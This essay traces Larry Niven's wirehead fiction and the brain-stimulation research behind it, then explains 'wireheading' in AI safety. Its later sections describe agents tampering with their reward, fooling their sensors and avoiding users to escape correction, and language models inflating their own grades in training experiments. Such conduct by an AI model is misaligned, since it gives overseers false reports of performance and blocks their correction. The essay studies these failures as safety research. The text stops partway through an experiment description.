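# Larry Niven's wireheads, the droud and the tasp, and what "wireheading" means in AI safety

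## The brain-stimulation experiments and Niven's first wirehead story

Larry Niven (born 1938) is an American science fiction writer best known for Known Space, a future history that spans dozens of stories and novels. Some of its characters are addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain. A surgeon runs a wire into the pleasure centre of a person's brain, the person feeds household electricity into it through a small transformer, and after that very little else matters to them. Niven calls such a person a current addict or wirehead, and the transformer a droud. Another device, the tasp, stimulates someone else's pleasure centre from a distance. Niven published the first wirehead story in January 1969. AI researchers later adopted the word "wireheading" for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal, the number it receives as a score for its behaviour. They also use it for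 a machine that makes people happy by stimulating their brains.

The fiction is based on a real effect that psychologists call brain stimulation reward, in which an animal or a person will work to receive electric current in certain regions of the brain. Psychologists had known about the effect for about fifteen years when Niven's story came out.

### What the rats did

In 1953, at McGill University in Montreal, James Olds and Peter Milner happened to notice that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the part of the test apparatus where it had received a pulse of current. For their 1954 paper, they let rats deliver the current themselves. Each of fifteen rats had a permanent electrode and was placed in a box with a lever. Pressing the lever sent a weak alternating current, of a few volts at most, into the rat's brain.

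The septal area, deep in the front of the brain, gave the highest scores. One rat with an electrode there pressed more than 7,500 times in twelve hours of testing, at an average of 742 presses an hour while the lever was live. When Olds and Milner cut the current, the pressing soon died away. Other sites gave weaker effects. At some the rats were indifferent, and at a few they did whatever they could to avoid the current.

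Olds continued to map the effect through the 1950s and recorded higher rates of lever-pressing. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region lower down that also helps to govern eating, pressed several thousand times an hour. They crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and tolerated stronger shocks for brain stimulation than for food. Olds also ran a 48-hour test, in which rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed until they were exhausted, while those with forebrain electrodes slowed down sharply after four to eight hours. The singular term "the pleasure centre" was therefore already a simplification, because the sites form a spread-out circuit and whether an animal becomes sated depends on where the electrode is placed.

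The popular story that the rats pressed until they starved, which Niven's fiction repeats, is true under one arrangement. When experimenters offered rats food and brain current for only a limited time each day, the rats spent that time on the current, giving up their only meal of the day to the point of starvation. In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer made food and the lever available around the clock, and their rats pressed a great deal but also stopped to eat and sleep. Olds's exhausted animals don't prove that rats will starve themselves either, since a healthy rat can survive two days without food. The experiments show that rats can choose brain current over food when they can't have both, but not that any animal with access to the current will starve.

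Niven's device also differs from the rat's box in a way that affects how much the experiments can support. The rats had to work for each short burst of stimulation, whereas a droud plugs into the wall and supplies current continuously while the addict does nothing. Experimenters have found that animals that work to start brain stimulation will often work to stop it too, which casts doubt on the idea that a continuous supply would be continuous bliss.

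### The human patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into the brains of mental patients in the 1950s. In HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, he argues that the primary symptom of schizophrenia is "a defect in the pleasure response" that leaves patients in near-constant fear or rage. Stimulating the pleasure sites seemed to switch off the opposing system, and Heath hoped to use this as a treatment. The most frequently cited case dates from 1972, three years after Niven's story, so the story can't have drawn on it. A young man whom Heath labelled B-19 received a self-stimulation unit in an attempt to change his sexual orientation. Heath reported that the man felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth" and protested whenever the staff took the unit away. Ethicists have since judged this line of work harshly.

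The Yale physiologist José Delgado gathered much of the human evidence into a book that came out in the same year as the story. Delgado (1969), in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, gives figures for one group of sixty-five patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, in whom surgeons had placed 643 electrode contacts:

| Response to stimulation | Number of contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
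| Definite good mood, slight euphoria | 31 |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, wanting more | 8 |
| Mixed pleasure and displeasure | 38 |
| "Orgasm", followed by complete satisfaction | 3 |
| Unpleasant: anxiety, sadness, fear, outbursts | about 200 |

These figures will probably surprise readers of the fiction. The most common result was mild calm. Around a third of the contacts made people feel worse, and only about one in eighty produced anything like a wirehead's rapture. Nobody in this group became so absorbed in pleasure that they neglected everything else. However, the surgeons were exploring the brain, not looking for its most rewarding spot, so someone who did look for it might produce stronger pleasure.

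Some of the pleasure was clearly real. Delgado describes an eleven-year-old boy with severe epilepsy who had been silent for five minutes when a pulse stimulated one point on his left temporal lobe. The boy immediately said that the doctors could keep him there longer if they gave him more of those. He said he felt good after eight of the sixteen stimulations of that point, but not once during the twenty-two minutes when Delgado stimulated other points.

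### Wanting and liking

A count of lever presses measures how hard an animal works for something, though for decades most people read it as a measure of enjoyment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career arguing that "wanting" and "liking" are separate processes in the brain. He uses "wanting" to mean the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, exerts on behaviour, and "liking" to mean the pleasure of having it. The two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together.

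To separate liking from wanting, Berridge needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on effort, and he found it in facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger that the reward circuit relies on. These rats would not seek food and would have starved without tube feeding. But they licked their lips at sugar just as normal rats do, so they still liked it even though they no longer wanted it.

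An earlier experiment is even more relevant to the wire. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, the region that produced Olds's highest pressing rates, in rats that ate greedily whenever the current was on. If the current made food more delicious, the rats should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and if anything they gaped more. The current made them want food without making them like it more.

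The human cases suggest that how often someone presses a button is a poor measure of pleasure. Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy, a patient of Heath's, who carried a stimulator with a built-in counter for seventeen weeks. The button he pressed most often was a septal one, which he said made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He could never reach it, and he often felt "impatient and anxious". In contrast, the three contacts in the table that produced "orgasm" left patients completely satisfied and for a while wanting no more, so those contacts would have scored badly if button-pressing measured pleasure.

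In 1986, doctors described a woman who had an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain and a dial to control it at home. She spent whole days stimulating her brain, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on her finger from turning the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

The boy's outburst and Heath's own account of B-19 are still evidence of pleasure, though Berridge and colleagues have questioned how much enjoyment B-19's case shows, rather than an urge to press again. But the evidence rules out inferring that the current feels wonderful just because subjects will not stop. Niven's premise relies on that inference, which is acceptable in fiction, but an argument about real brains would have to establish the pleasure separately.

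### "Death by Ecstasy"

Niven's story appeared in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction* as "The Organleggers". Later printings, including those in the collections *The Long ARM of Gil Hamilton* and *Flatlander*, use the title "Death by Ecstasy". SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* describes it as a hybrid of science fiction and detective story, the first in a series about Gil Hamilton. Hamilton works for the ARM, the police force of a United Nations that governs Earth. He regularly hunts organleggers, criminals who kidnap people and sell their organs for transplant. He used to mine asteroids in the Belt, whose independent-minded inhabitants, the Belters, distrust Earth and its people.

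The opening, reprinted on the bookseller AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page, is set in November 2123, on an Earth of eighteen billion people. A tenant in a huge Los Angeles apartment block is two weeks behind with the rent and doesn't answer the manager's knock, and a judge reluctantly grants permission to enter. Inside is Owen Jennison, who mined with Hamilton for three years and named him as next of kin. He has starved to death in an armchair. He is grinning, partly because little is left of his face but dried skin over the skull. A small black cylinder sticks out of the top of his head, and a cord runs from it to a wall socket. Niven identifies the cylinder in the scene's last line as "a droud, a current addict's transformer."

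Later descriptions blur that phrase. The droud is the part that plugs in. As the fan-run Larry Niven Wiki correctly explains, surgery leaves a wire in the head that reaches the pleasure center, and the wirehead uses the droud to connect that wire to a source of current. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance, for instance, instead describes the droud as a cylinder implanted in the skull. The job needs a transformer, since wall voltage is far higher than anything Olds and Milner put into a rat. In principle, the addict can unplug the droud at any moment and leave the wire in place.

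According to the SFF Remembrance reviewer, most people in Jennison's world have little pity for current addicts and think they have only themselves to blame, since everyone who gets the operation knows that addiction will follow. The attitude was an old one in the genre. Silverberg (1974), in *Drug Themes in Science Fiction*, a survey for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, found that until about the mid-1960s science fiction writers had mostly treated a drug user's habit as a sign of weak character, much as mainstream novelists treated heavy drinking.

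Hamilton doesn't believe that Jennison did this to himself, first because of the room. It is a windowless box with furniture that folds into the walls and floor, and no Belter he knows would have rented it. The few clothes in the closet are new. Belters own little but guard what they own, yet there are no souvenirs. Jennison hadn't even phoned to say he was on Earth. Then Julio Ordaz, the Los Angeles detective on the case, suggests that perhaps Jennison "didn't notice his surroundings". This badly weakens Hamilton's argument, because a man who cared only about the current could be expected to live in such a room. Hamilton's remaining reason is his knowledge that Jennison was not someone who would take the wire.

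He is right. Someone else had put Jennison on the current and made sure he could not get free. The man who sold the plug turns out to be a contact of Loren, one of the city's chief organleggers and the gang lord whose case was on Hamilton's desk when the phone rang. In *Good Science, Bad Characters*, mtvessel (2014) describes the plug as short-circuited. The murder method is slow, but it leaves no wound and no poison. The current has to hold the victim in the chair, because the killers can't leave him in ropes if the scene is to pass for an addict's lonely death.

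The disguise also depends on the public's contempt for addicts. Most investigators who found a dead man with a droud in his head would assume he had brought it on himself and stop there, since the body doesn't show whether he consented. If Jennison hadn't had a friend who was a policeman, they would have concluded that he was weak.

### A parable about temptation?

People tend to remember the image of the grinning corpse and forget the solution. Jennison never agreed to be connected, just as Olds and Milner's rats never volunteered for surgery, so the plot doesn't support reading the image as a warning that people offered perfect pleasure will starve for it. His death shows what the current does, in Niven's world, to a person who is already connected. If the story suggests anything about who would agree to be connected, it suggests that some people would refuse, because Hamilton's whole case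 rests on that belief and he turns out to be right.

The murder, however, works only in a society where voluntary wireheads are common enough for one more to attract no notice. The story therefore assumes that plenty of people in 2123 have given in to the temptation, but they stay unnamed in the background, and Niven says little about why they did it. He shows a wirehead's inner life in the later Ringworld novels, through Louis Wu.

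In his survey, Silverberg sorts fictional drugs by their use. His categories include euphorics, which simply give pleasure, and "mind controllers", with which one party limits or directs the desires of another. The droud looks like a euphoric in the opening scene of Niven's story, but by the end the reader knows that someone else decided to plug it in, which makes it a mind controller. Writers had imagined compulsory pleasure before. Silverberg cites James Gunn's *The Joy Makers* (1961), in which a repressive government keeps itself going with mandatory euphorics. In Niven's version, a surgeon and a wall socket are enough to impose it.

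Delgado considered the same worry that year as a researcher. His book *Physical Control of the Mind* describes "stimoceivers", miniature radio sets that let an experimenter stimulate the brain of a freely moving animal or person. He acknowledged the fear that some people might use such equipment to control others against their will, but called the danger "quite improbable" and said the expected clinical and scientific benefits outweighed it.

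### Where the word "wirehead" comes from

There is little evidence that "wirehead" was coined in "Death by Ecstasy", though reference works often say so. In the opening scene, where Niven introduces the habit, he uses the term "current addict". The Larry Niven Wiki treats the two terms as synonyms and cites *Flatlander* and *The Ringworld Engineers*, but *Flatlander* is a 1995 collection of stories written over a quarter of a century, so the citation can't date the word to 1969.

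The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which arranges words by the earliest use its editors have found, lists "organlegging" under 1969 but doesn't list "wirehead" under any year from 1969 through 1973. This is only weak evidence that the word wasn't in print by then, since the editors could easily have missed an early use in a magazine story. The date of its first printed use hasn't been established. The use of "wirehead" for an addict very probably comes from Niven's fiction, but it may have appeared some years after his first story about such an addict.

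The slang spread beyond science fiction readers. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, defines *wirehead* as a hardware hacker, especially one who works on communications equipment, or an expert in local networks. Its editors say the word probably comes from science fiction slang for an addict of electrical brain stimulation.

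## The tasp and Louis Wu's addiction in the Ringworld novels

Niven's *Ringworld* (1970), which won the Hugo and Nebula awards, features a second pleasure device, the tasp, which is used in a different way. The novel follows four travellers to an artificial ring, a million miles wide, that circles a distant star. Two of them are human, the bored two-hundred-year-old Louis Wu and the twenty-year-old Teela Brown. Speaker-to-Animals is a kzin, a large orange carnivore whose species has lost several wars against humanity. Nessus, who recruits the other three and carries a hidden tasp, is a puppeteer, a two-headed, three-legged alien from a species that has made a philosophy of cowardice.

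### Pleasure as a weapon

A tasp induces an electric current in the pleasure centre of someone else's brain from a distance. A wirehead has had surgery and decides when to plug in, but a tasp can be used on someone who has had no surgery and has not consented, and who may learn of it only when the jolt arrives. Doug McElwain, in an essay for Reactor's *Ringworld 40th Anniversary* (2010), describes it as a human device that the puppeteers miniaturized and turned into an implant, and says that it works on both human and kzinti brains. Nessus carries the implant and uses it on targets who have none.

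Niven doesn't really explain how the beam finds the right spot, and brain-stimulation research gives little reason to think it could, because the effect depends so heavily on the exact site. A device that hits the right cells in a moving head, in two species that evolved on different planets, is a plot convenience.

On Earth, people use tasps for practical jokes. A prankster hides in a park, picks out a stranger and gives them a moment of intense joy, which pranksters call "making their day". According to Listverse, a character in *Ringworld* says that the real fun is using a tasp on other people, and that the police are always picking up "taspers" in public parks. The encyclopedia entry *Tasp* adds that the ARM, Gil Hamilton's police force, eventually banned the practice. A single jolt seems to do most victims no lasting harm, as Niven writes in the sequel that most people can take it.

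Nessus has a more serious use for the tasp, which lets him halt an attack without wounding the attacker. As David Sooby notes in another essay for Reactor's *Ringworld 40th Anniversary* (2010), Speaker keeps trying to take control of the expedition. Nessus could hardly stop him by force, and Penguin Random House, the novel's publisher, credits him with "a built-in survival pattern of nonviolence". According to *Tasp*, a strong enough jolt of pleasure can disable someone as completely as pain can.

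Pleasure and pain have different effects afterwards, though. A creature that has been in pain wants to escape or kill whoever caused it, while one that has felt the tasp may want to feel it again, which only the holder can arrange. With repeated use the victim becomes addicted, and the holder's control grows. Unlike Olds and Milner's rats, the victim has no lever and can only try to please the holder. In Berridge's terms, wanting without liking would be enough to maintain this control, because the victim would still seek the next jolt. The threat of addiction also gives a proud kzin who understands it a good reason to behave before he needs another dose.

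The tasp suits the puppeteers, who prefer managing others to fighting them. The travellers learn that the puppeteers have interfered with Earth's birth lottery to breed humans for luck, and with the wars between humans and kzinti to breed the kzinti for docility. Those schemes took generations to change whole populations, but Nessus can use the tasp to manipulate an individual in minutes.

His other victim is Halrloprillalar, or Prill, a native of the Ringworld who once served aboard a starship. The stranded travellers need her help to leave, and Nessus uses the tasp on her repeatedly until she is dependent on it. According to TV Tropes, he means to enslave her to Louis, but Louis is disgusted, refuses to take advantage of her and helps her break the addiction. TV Tropes is written by fans, so its account of the cure may be unreliable.

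Prill's case is worse than Speaker's in one respect, because Nessus changes what she wants, whereas Speaker still wants what he wanted before and gives way because he fears the alternative. Prill may cooperate gladly afterwards, but her gladness is not evidence that she has agreed to anything, since Nessus produced it. In Silverberg's terms, the tasp is a "mind controller" from its first use.

### Louis under the wire

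*The Ringworld Engineers* (1979) takes place twenty-three years later, and Louis is now addicted to the current. In the novel's first sentence, which Open Library's *The Ringworld engineers* reproduces, he is "under the wire when two men came to invade his privacy". The intruders see the droud on his head and expect a starved, helpless addict. Louis beats them both while still smiling, with the current running.

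Louis had the operation between the two expeditions and has been an addict for years when the novel opens. Boredom had troubled him for much longer. Goodreads' *The Ringworld Engineers Quotes* includes the line, "Nothing lasts. You can't do any one thing for two hundred years." In this view, marriages, careers and hobbies are good for about twenty years each, and Louis has already been through a great many of them. Later, about to jump over a railing in a flying belt, he wonders whether he had needed danger all along and not the wire. This is only a guess made in a moment of excitement, but it suggests that he turned to the current because the rest of his life bored him.

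In the early years the wire nearly killed Louis Wu, who neglected himself until he was filthy and skeletal. Then he built a timer into his supply that gave him fifteen hours of current, followed by twelve hours for sleep and looking after himself. Powered by Robots' *Book Review of "The Ringworld Engineers" by Larry Niven* explains that the timer brings him out of his euphoria before he dies of thirst or hunger.

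Louis has made his timer so fiddly that resetting it takes twenty minutes of close concentration, because an addict could simply restart an ordinary one. Akin's *FDA Considers Approving Droud?* credits this feature with giving Louis time to eat. While the current is on, Louis has no wish to stop, so the timer has to turn it off. Once it's off, he badly wants to start again, but a craving that would easily make him flick a switch may not last through twenty minutes of tedious work. The woman with the pain implant had only her family to keep the control from her, and a family, unlike a timer, can give in.

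### Louis is not addicted to a tasp

Many summaries get the device wrong. On Fandom's Larry Niven Wiki, the plot summary in *Ringworld Engineers (novel)* describes Louis as "addicted to the use of a tasp". Akin mistakenly describes the droud as a tasp that surgeons implant in the head.

Louis Wu uses a droud rather than a tasp. In the opening chapter of *Ringworld's Children* (2004), reprinted as Macmillan's *Louis Wu*, Niven defines the droud as "the connector between any wall socket and Louis Wu's brain", and Louis feels under his hair for the socket it plugs into. A tasp would need neither a socket in his head nor wall current. Fantasy Literature's *The Ringworld Engineers by Larry Niven* also correctly describes a wire implanted in his brain.

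Describing Louis as a tasp addict changes the story. If he were addicted to a tasp, he would be in Prill's position, dependent on someone else to decide when he felt pleasure and unable to ration himself. He can build a timer only because he controls his own supply.

### The youngest sin

Niven follows the opening fight with a short history of current addiction. He calls it "the youngest of mankind's sins" and writes that most human cultures have at some time regarded it as a major scourge, because it takes users out of the labour market and leaves them to die of self-neglect. Jennison's death was supposed to look like an addict's death from self-neglect.

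Some generations later, Niven writes, the same cultures usually come to see the wire as a mixed blessing. Alcohol, drugs and gambling can't compete with it. It also puts the dealers out of business, because a customer who has paid for the operation needs only household current and never has to come back. People who would have become addicted to something else are happier on the wire and take longer to die, but they tend not to have children. By Louis's time, people prone to addiction to the wire or any lesser habit have been dying out in this way for eight hundred years.

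The dates roughly fit. Jennison dies in 2123 and *Ringworld* takes place in the middle of the twenty-ninth century, so the sequel comes about 750 years after the first story, or twenty-five generations of thirty years each. Susceptibility to the wire could become much rarer in that time if it were strongly heritable and addicts had far fewer children than other people. Niven assumes both conditions. His account also counts against the idea that the wire overpowers everyone equally, since selection works only if some people are less vulnerable than others.

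Louis doesn't fit the pattern very well. Eight centuries of selection have not stopped an intelligent, adventurous man from becoming a wirehead. One explanation is that selection acts through who has children, so it could remove nearly everyone who would take the wire at twenty but do little to remove those who would first take it at two hundred. Niven's people live that long because they take boosterspice, a drug that holds off ageing.

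### The Hindmost's captive

The kidnapper in *The Ringworld Engineers* is the Hindmost, a deposed leader of the puppeteers who wants his position back. According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Ringworld Engineers*, he plans to return from the Ringworld with machines that turn one kind of matter into another. Louis had speculated about such machines on the first expedition, but they turn out not to exist. The Hindmost takes Louis and Speaker, who has since earned the name Chmeee. He had also meant to take Prill, but she has died from the conditions in which the United Nations held her.

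A wirehead on a planet can get current from a wall socket without depending on anyone, but aboard the Hindmost's ship Louis depends on the Hindmost, who controls the power and can lock the doors. Because the Hindmost can supply or withhold the current, the droud gives him much the same hold over Louis that the tasp gave Nessus over Prill, though he didn't have to create the addiction and doesn't have to aim a device. Louis might therefore be expected to do as he is told.

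Louis sees this, and it gives him a reason to stop. The Kara.Reviews reviewer describes him as struggling to quit to escape the Hindmost's control, and the Powered by Robots reviewer thinks he does it partly out of spite. He goes through withdrawal and depression. At some point he hands the droud to Chmeee and watches the kzin batter it to pieces. This goes further than the timer, which had only made returning to the current tedious. As his head clears, he gets better at working out who built the Ringworld and how to stop it from drifting into its sun. He also cuts the ship's hyperdrive in half, which strands his kidnapper there with him.

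### How strong is the wire?

Akin points out that Louis beats his addiction to the wire, though with difficulty. Readers often come away believing that nobody can resist it. The blurb on Hachette UK's *Ringworld Engineers* presents Louis as nearly hopeless, and Akin calls his habit the greatest form of addiction ever known to mankind.

The wire in the novels is powerful but not irresistible. It has killed people on many worlds, and it reduced Louis to a skeleton before he built the timer. If he had been unable to resist it, he would have spent every free minute getting back to the current and never built the timer. He would also have been an easy victim for the two intruders. Instead, he lives on a schedule for years and quits when he has a strong enough reason.

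Louis's recovery is weak evidence that other wireheads could quit. The Kara.Reviews reviewer finds it a little quick, while granting that Niven shows the temptation persisting, and an adventure novel needs a hero who can function by the middle of the book. Louis is also an unusual addict. He is descended from twenty-odd generations of people who mostly avoided the wire, and he is stubborn even compared with them. An average citizen of 2123 might well have done worse. The novels support only the claim that the wire kills many of the people who use it, but some can ration it and at least one can give it up.

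Louis faces the temptation again in *Ringworld's Children*, at least twelve years after the hyperdrive incident. He wakes in an automatic medical machine and finds a new droud on a table in the Hindmost's cabin, where someone has left it as bait. His hand creeps into his hair before he has decided anything, but the machine has rebuilt his skull without a socket, and he laughs wildly. When the ship's automatic voice starts to direct him to a source of current, he interrupts it to ask for breakfast. The scene leaves open what he would have done with a working socket, but the movement of his hand suggests that he still wanted the current more than a decade after his habit ended.

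The American-born Canadian writer Spider Robinson wrote a darker story about wireheading in *Mindkiller* (1982), a novel that grew out of a 1979 short story (Brown, 2020, *The Future's Right Around the Corner*). A burglar finds a woman who has connected herself to the current in order to die, nurses her back to health and joins her in hunting the companies that sell the equipment. The trail leads to a man who, according to Kirkus Reviews, can induce the same ecstasy from a distance or erase people's memories. In the acknowledgements of Baen's edition, Robinson thanks Olds and Milner for starting the whole thing and calls "Death by Ecstasy" "probably the definitive story on the subject".

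## Wireheading as a machine tampering with its own reward

In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length work on AI safety, Yudkowsky (2001) cites Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" and Robinson's *Mindkiller* to explain the word "wirehead". He credits Niven with the word and applies it to machines. A "wirehead AI" has replaced its goal with the indicator that was supposed to show progress towards that goal.

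Later authors often leave out the fiction. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) and Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026) both trace the term to Olds and Milner's rats. Yampolskiy also applies the word very broadly, counting counterfeit money, exam cheating and paid product reviews as human wireheading.

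By 2016 "wireheading" was a standard term in AI safety. That year Everitt and Hutter used it in the title of *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) included both reward hacking and wireheading among its problems, as Metoyer notes in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026).

### Reward, gaming and tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. At each step the agent, the program being trained, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The reward comes from a reward function, usually software that computes a score from information about the world. For a cleaning robot, that information might come from a dirt sensor. The designer wants a clean floor, but the robot receives only the score, so the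 method works as long as higher scores go with cleaner floors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls the number the agent receives the observed reward, and the number the designer would have wanted to give the intended reward.

Reward hacking means getting a high observed reward in a way the designer did not intend. It usually doesn't involve tampering with how the reward is computed. For example, a designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward without hitting anything, and the robot may learn to drive in circles. The reward function works correctly, but the designer chose a bad one. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of reward hacking "gaming".

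In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the scoring itself. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code with a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to write any score into the game's memory. A better scoring rule would not help, because the agent could overwrite that too.

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two kinds. An agent can change the reward function, as in the *Super Mario* case, or it can leave the function intact and feed it false information, for instance by covering the dirt sensor. They also point out that an agent's actions count as tampering only because of what the designer intended. To the agent, the computer that holds the reward function is an object in the world like any other.

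One real case of a program tampering with its own reward predates the use of "wireheading" in AI. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, wrote its own rules for making discoveries and rated them by their results. One rule soon had nearly the highest rating possible. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He then put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. Yudkowsky thinks this can work for an early system but not in the long term, and Yampolskiy adds that a much more capable machine might break the protection or get someone else to remove it.

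### The delusion box

Eurisko found its trick by accident, but in 2011 Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that an ideally rational reward-maximizer would tamper with its reward deliberately. They based their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner that no real computer could run, and gave each one a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace what the world sends with anything it chooses. The reward is part of what the agent observes, so the agent can use the box to set it permanently to the maximum.

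The agent starts out unsure whether such a box exists. Let *P* be its estimate of the probability that it does, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least *P*. Ignoring the box is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), because even in a world with no box the agent can't average more than 1. Using the box is therefore the better choice once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold rises with *r* but stays below 1 for any *r* below 1. An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will still do so at about 91 per cent.

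Ring and Orseau examined three other designs. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to fake them. An agent that scores points for correct predictions uses the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid constant use of the box, since it learns nothing about the world from invented observations. Bill Hibbard objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The reasoning about the reward-maximizer is still short and hard to fault, since an agent that cares only about a number will set that number itself if it can.

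### Ten steps of work

An invented example shows where this reasoning might be blocked. An agent has ten steps. Honest work earns 1 a step, for a total of 10. Tampering takes two steps, which earn nothing, but then the signal reads 10 at each of the remaining eight steps whatever the agent does, for a total of 80. An agent that picks the plan with the highest total reading will tamper. It would do so for any reading above 1.25 a step. With a reading of 10, tampering beats honest work even when only three steps remain.

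Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy they call current-RF optimization ("RF" stands for reward function), which changes how the agent scores its options but not which options it has. A standard agent scores each future step with whatever reward function will be installed by then. Their agent predicts the future states of the world and scores all of them with its current reward function.

| Plan | Total reading of the signal | Score by the present function |
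|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper, then do nothing | 80 | 0 |
| Tamper, then go back to work | 80 | 8 |

The present reward function gives points for work, and tampering with the signal produces no work, so tampering goes from the best plan to the worst and nobody has to guard the reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for machines that rewrite their own code. Yudkowsky had already described it informally in 2001. He wrote that an AI would react with "Uh oh" if it foresaw a future full of pleasure from a broken goal system, because it would judge that future by the goals it has today.

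A person deciding whether to accept Niven's wire can score the choice either way. They have every reason to accept if they ask how good life will feel with the current on, but they will probably refuse if they ask what will happen to their children, friends and work, even if they are certain they would be delighted afterwards. Gil Hamilton's belief that Owen Jennison would never take the wire fits the second way of scoring. Tomasik (2014) applies the same reasoning to agents in general and suggests that many will avoid wireheading, either because they don't know how to do it or because they can see that it would defeat their current goals.

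The comparison is imperfect because people usually value pleasure, while the present function in the example assigns no value to a high reading. A bored or miserable person could weigh everything by their present values and still choose the wire.

### Resisting correction

An agent that protects its current goals may also resist people who want to fix a mistake in them. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. Some tiles also let the agent change the function's settings itself.

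A standard reward-maximizer uses the tiles to make both objects give reward and collects both. An agent that scores the future by its current reward function behaves differently depending on how it plans. If it takes into account that a new function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will always control its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction on its way and collects diamonds.

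In the ten-step example, neither version tampers. The one that accounts for its changed behaviour predicts that it would do nothing after tampering, so it scores the plan at 0. The other predicts that it would go back to work and scores the plan at 8, which is still less than 10. Only the second version lets people correct it, but it is inconsistent, since it may spend several steps piling up rocks and then have to clear them away. It is also no better at protecting its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one version for every case.

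Scoring by the present function also doesn't stop an agent from deceiving its own sensors. If the function takes its information from a camera, the agent can get a full score by taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own safeguards. Hibbard explored one approach, which is to score the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. If the model is accurate, it will represent the picture as a picture and not as a clean floor.

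### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

The argument so far assumes an agent that compares totals and picks the largest. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges that assumption. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. One example is an agent that would take the reward for eating pizza without eating the pizza. Turner thinks ordinary training will not usually produce such an agent.

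This is because the training algorithm uses the reward after an action to decide how much to adjust the network, and in which direction. The network then acts on the tendencies those adjustments have produced. A robot rewarded for fetching pizza may simply have learned to fetch pizza, with no internal representation of the reward. If it has never tampered with its reward, training has never strengthened tampering, so the 80 points in the example have no influence on what it does.

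Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which include the common algorithms PPO and REINFORCE. A program that instead plans ahead, searching possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward, is built to pursue reward, and the delusion-box argument applies to it directly. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern goes further, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

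On Turner's account, tampering can also begin by accident. If an agent happens to tamper with its reward during training and is rewarded for it, the algorithm will reinforce that action just as it would reinforce doing the intended task. Two recent experiments test roughly this situation, both with algorithms that Turner names.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarizing a news article in one sentence. In one version, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the last, the model's own grade was the reward, so it could earn full marks by awarding them to itself. Each training run lasted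 500 rounds.

When Llama controlled its own reward on the summarizing task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, both were around 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summarizing, it was about 0.92 when the self-grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the self-grade had no effect on the reward. More than half of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that appeared without an incentive, and controlling the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, where an answer is either right or wrong, inflation was only about 0.20 even when the models controlled their reward.

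The low accuracy is not very surprising, because the self-graded version did not reward good answers. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do competent work. The experiment also made tampering as easy as possible, since the models only had to write down a higher number and didn't have to discover a hidden reward channel or get past any protection. It shows that training will strengthen tampering that is this easy, which Turner's account would also predict.

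### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer tested whether limiting the total reward makes tampering harmless. The agents had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Besides a reward for finishing, they received one modelled on appetite. Each agent had three "needs", for exploring, grasping and opening, which grew over time. It earned reward by relieving these needs and lost reward as they grew back, so it could never gain more than 0.75 from relief over a whole run.

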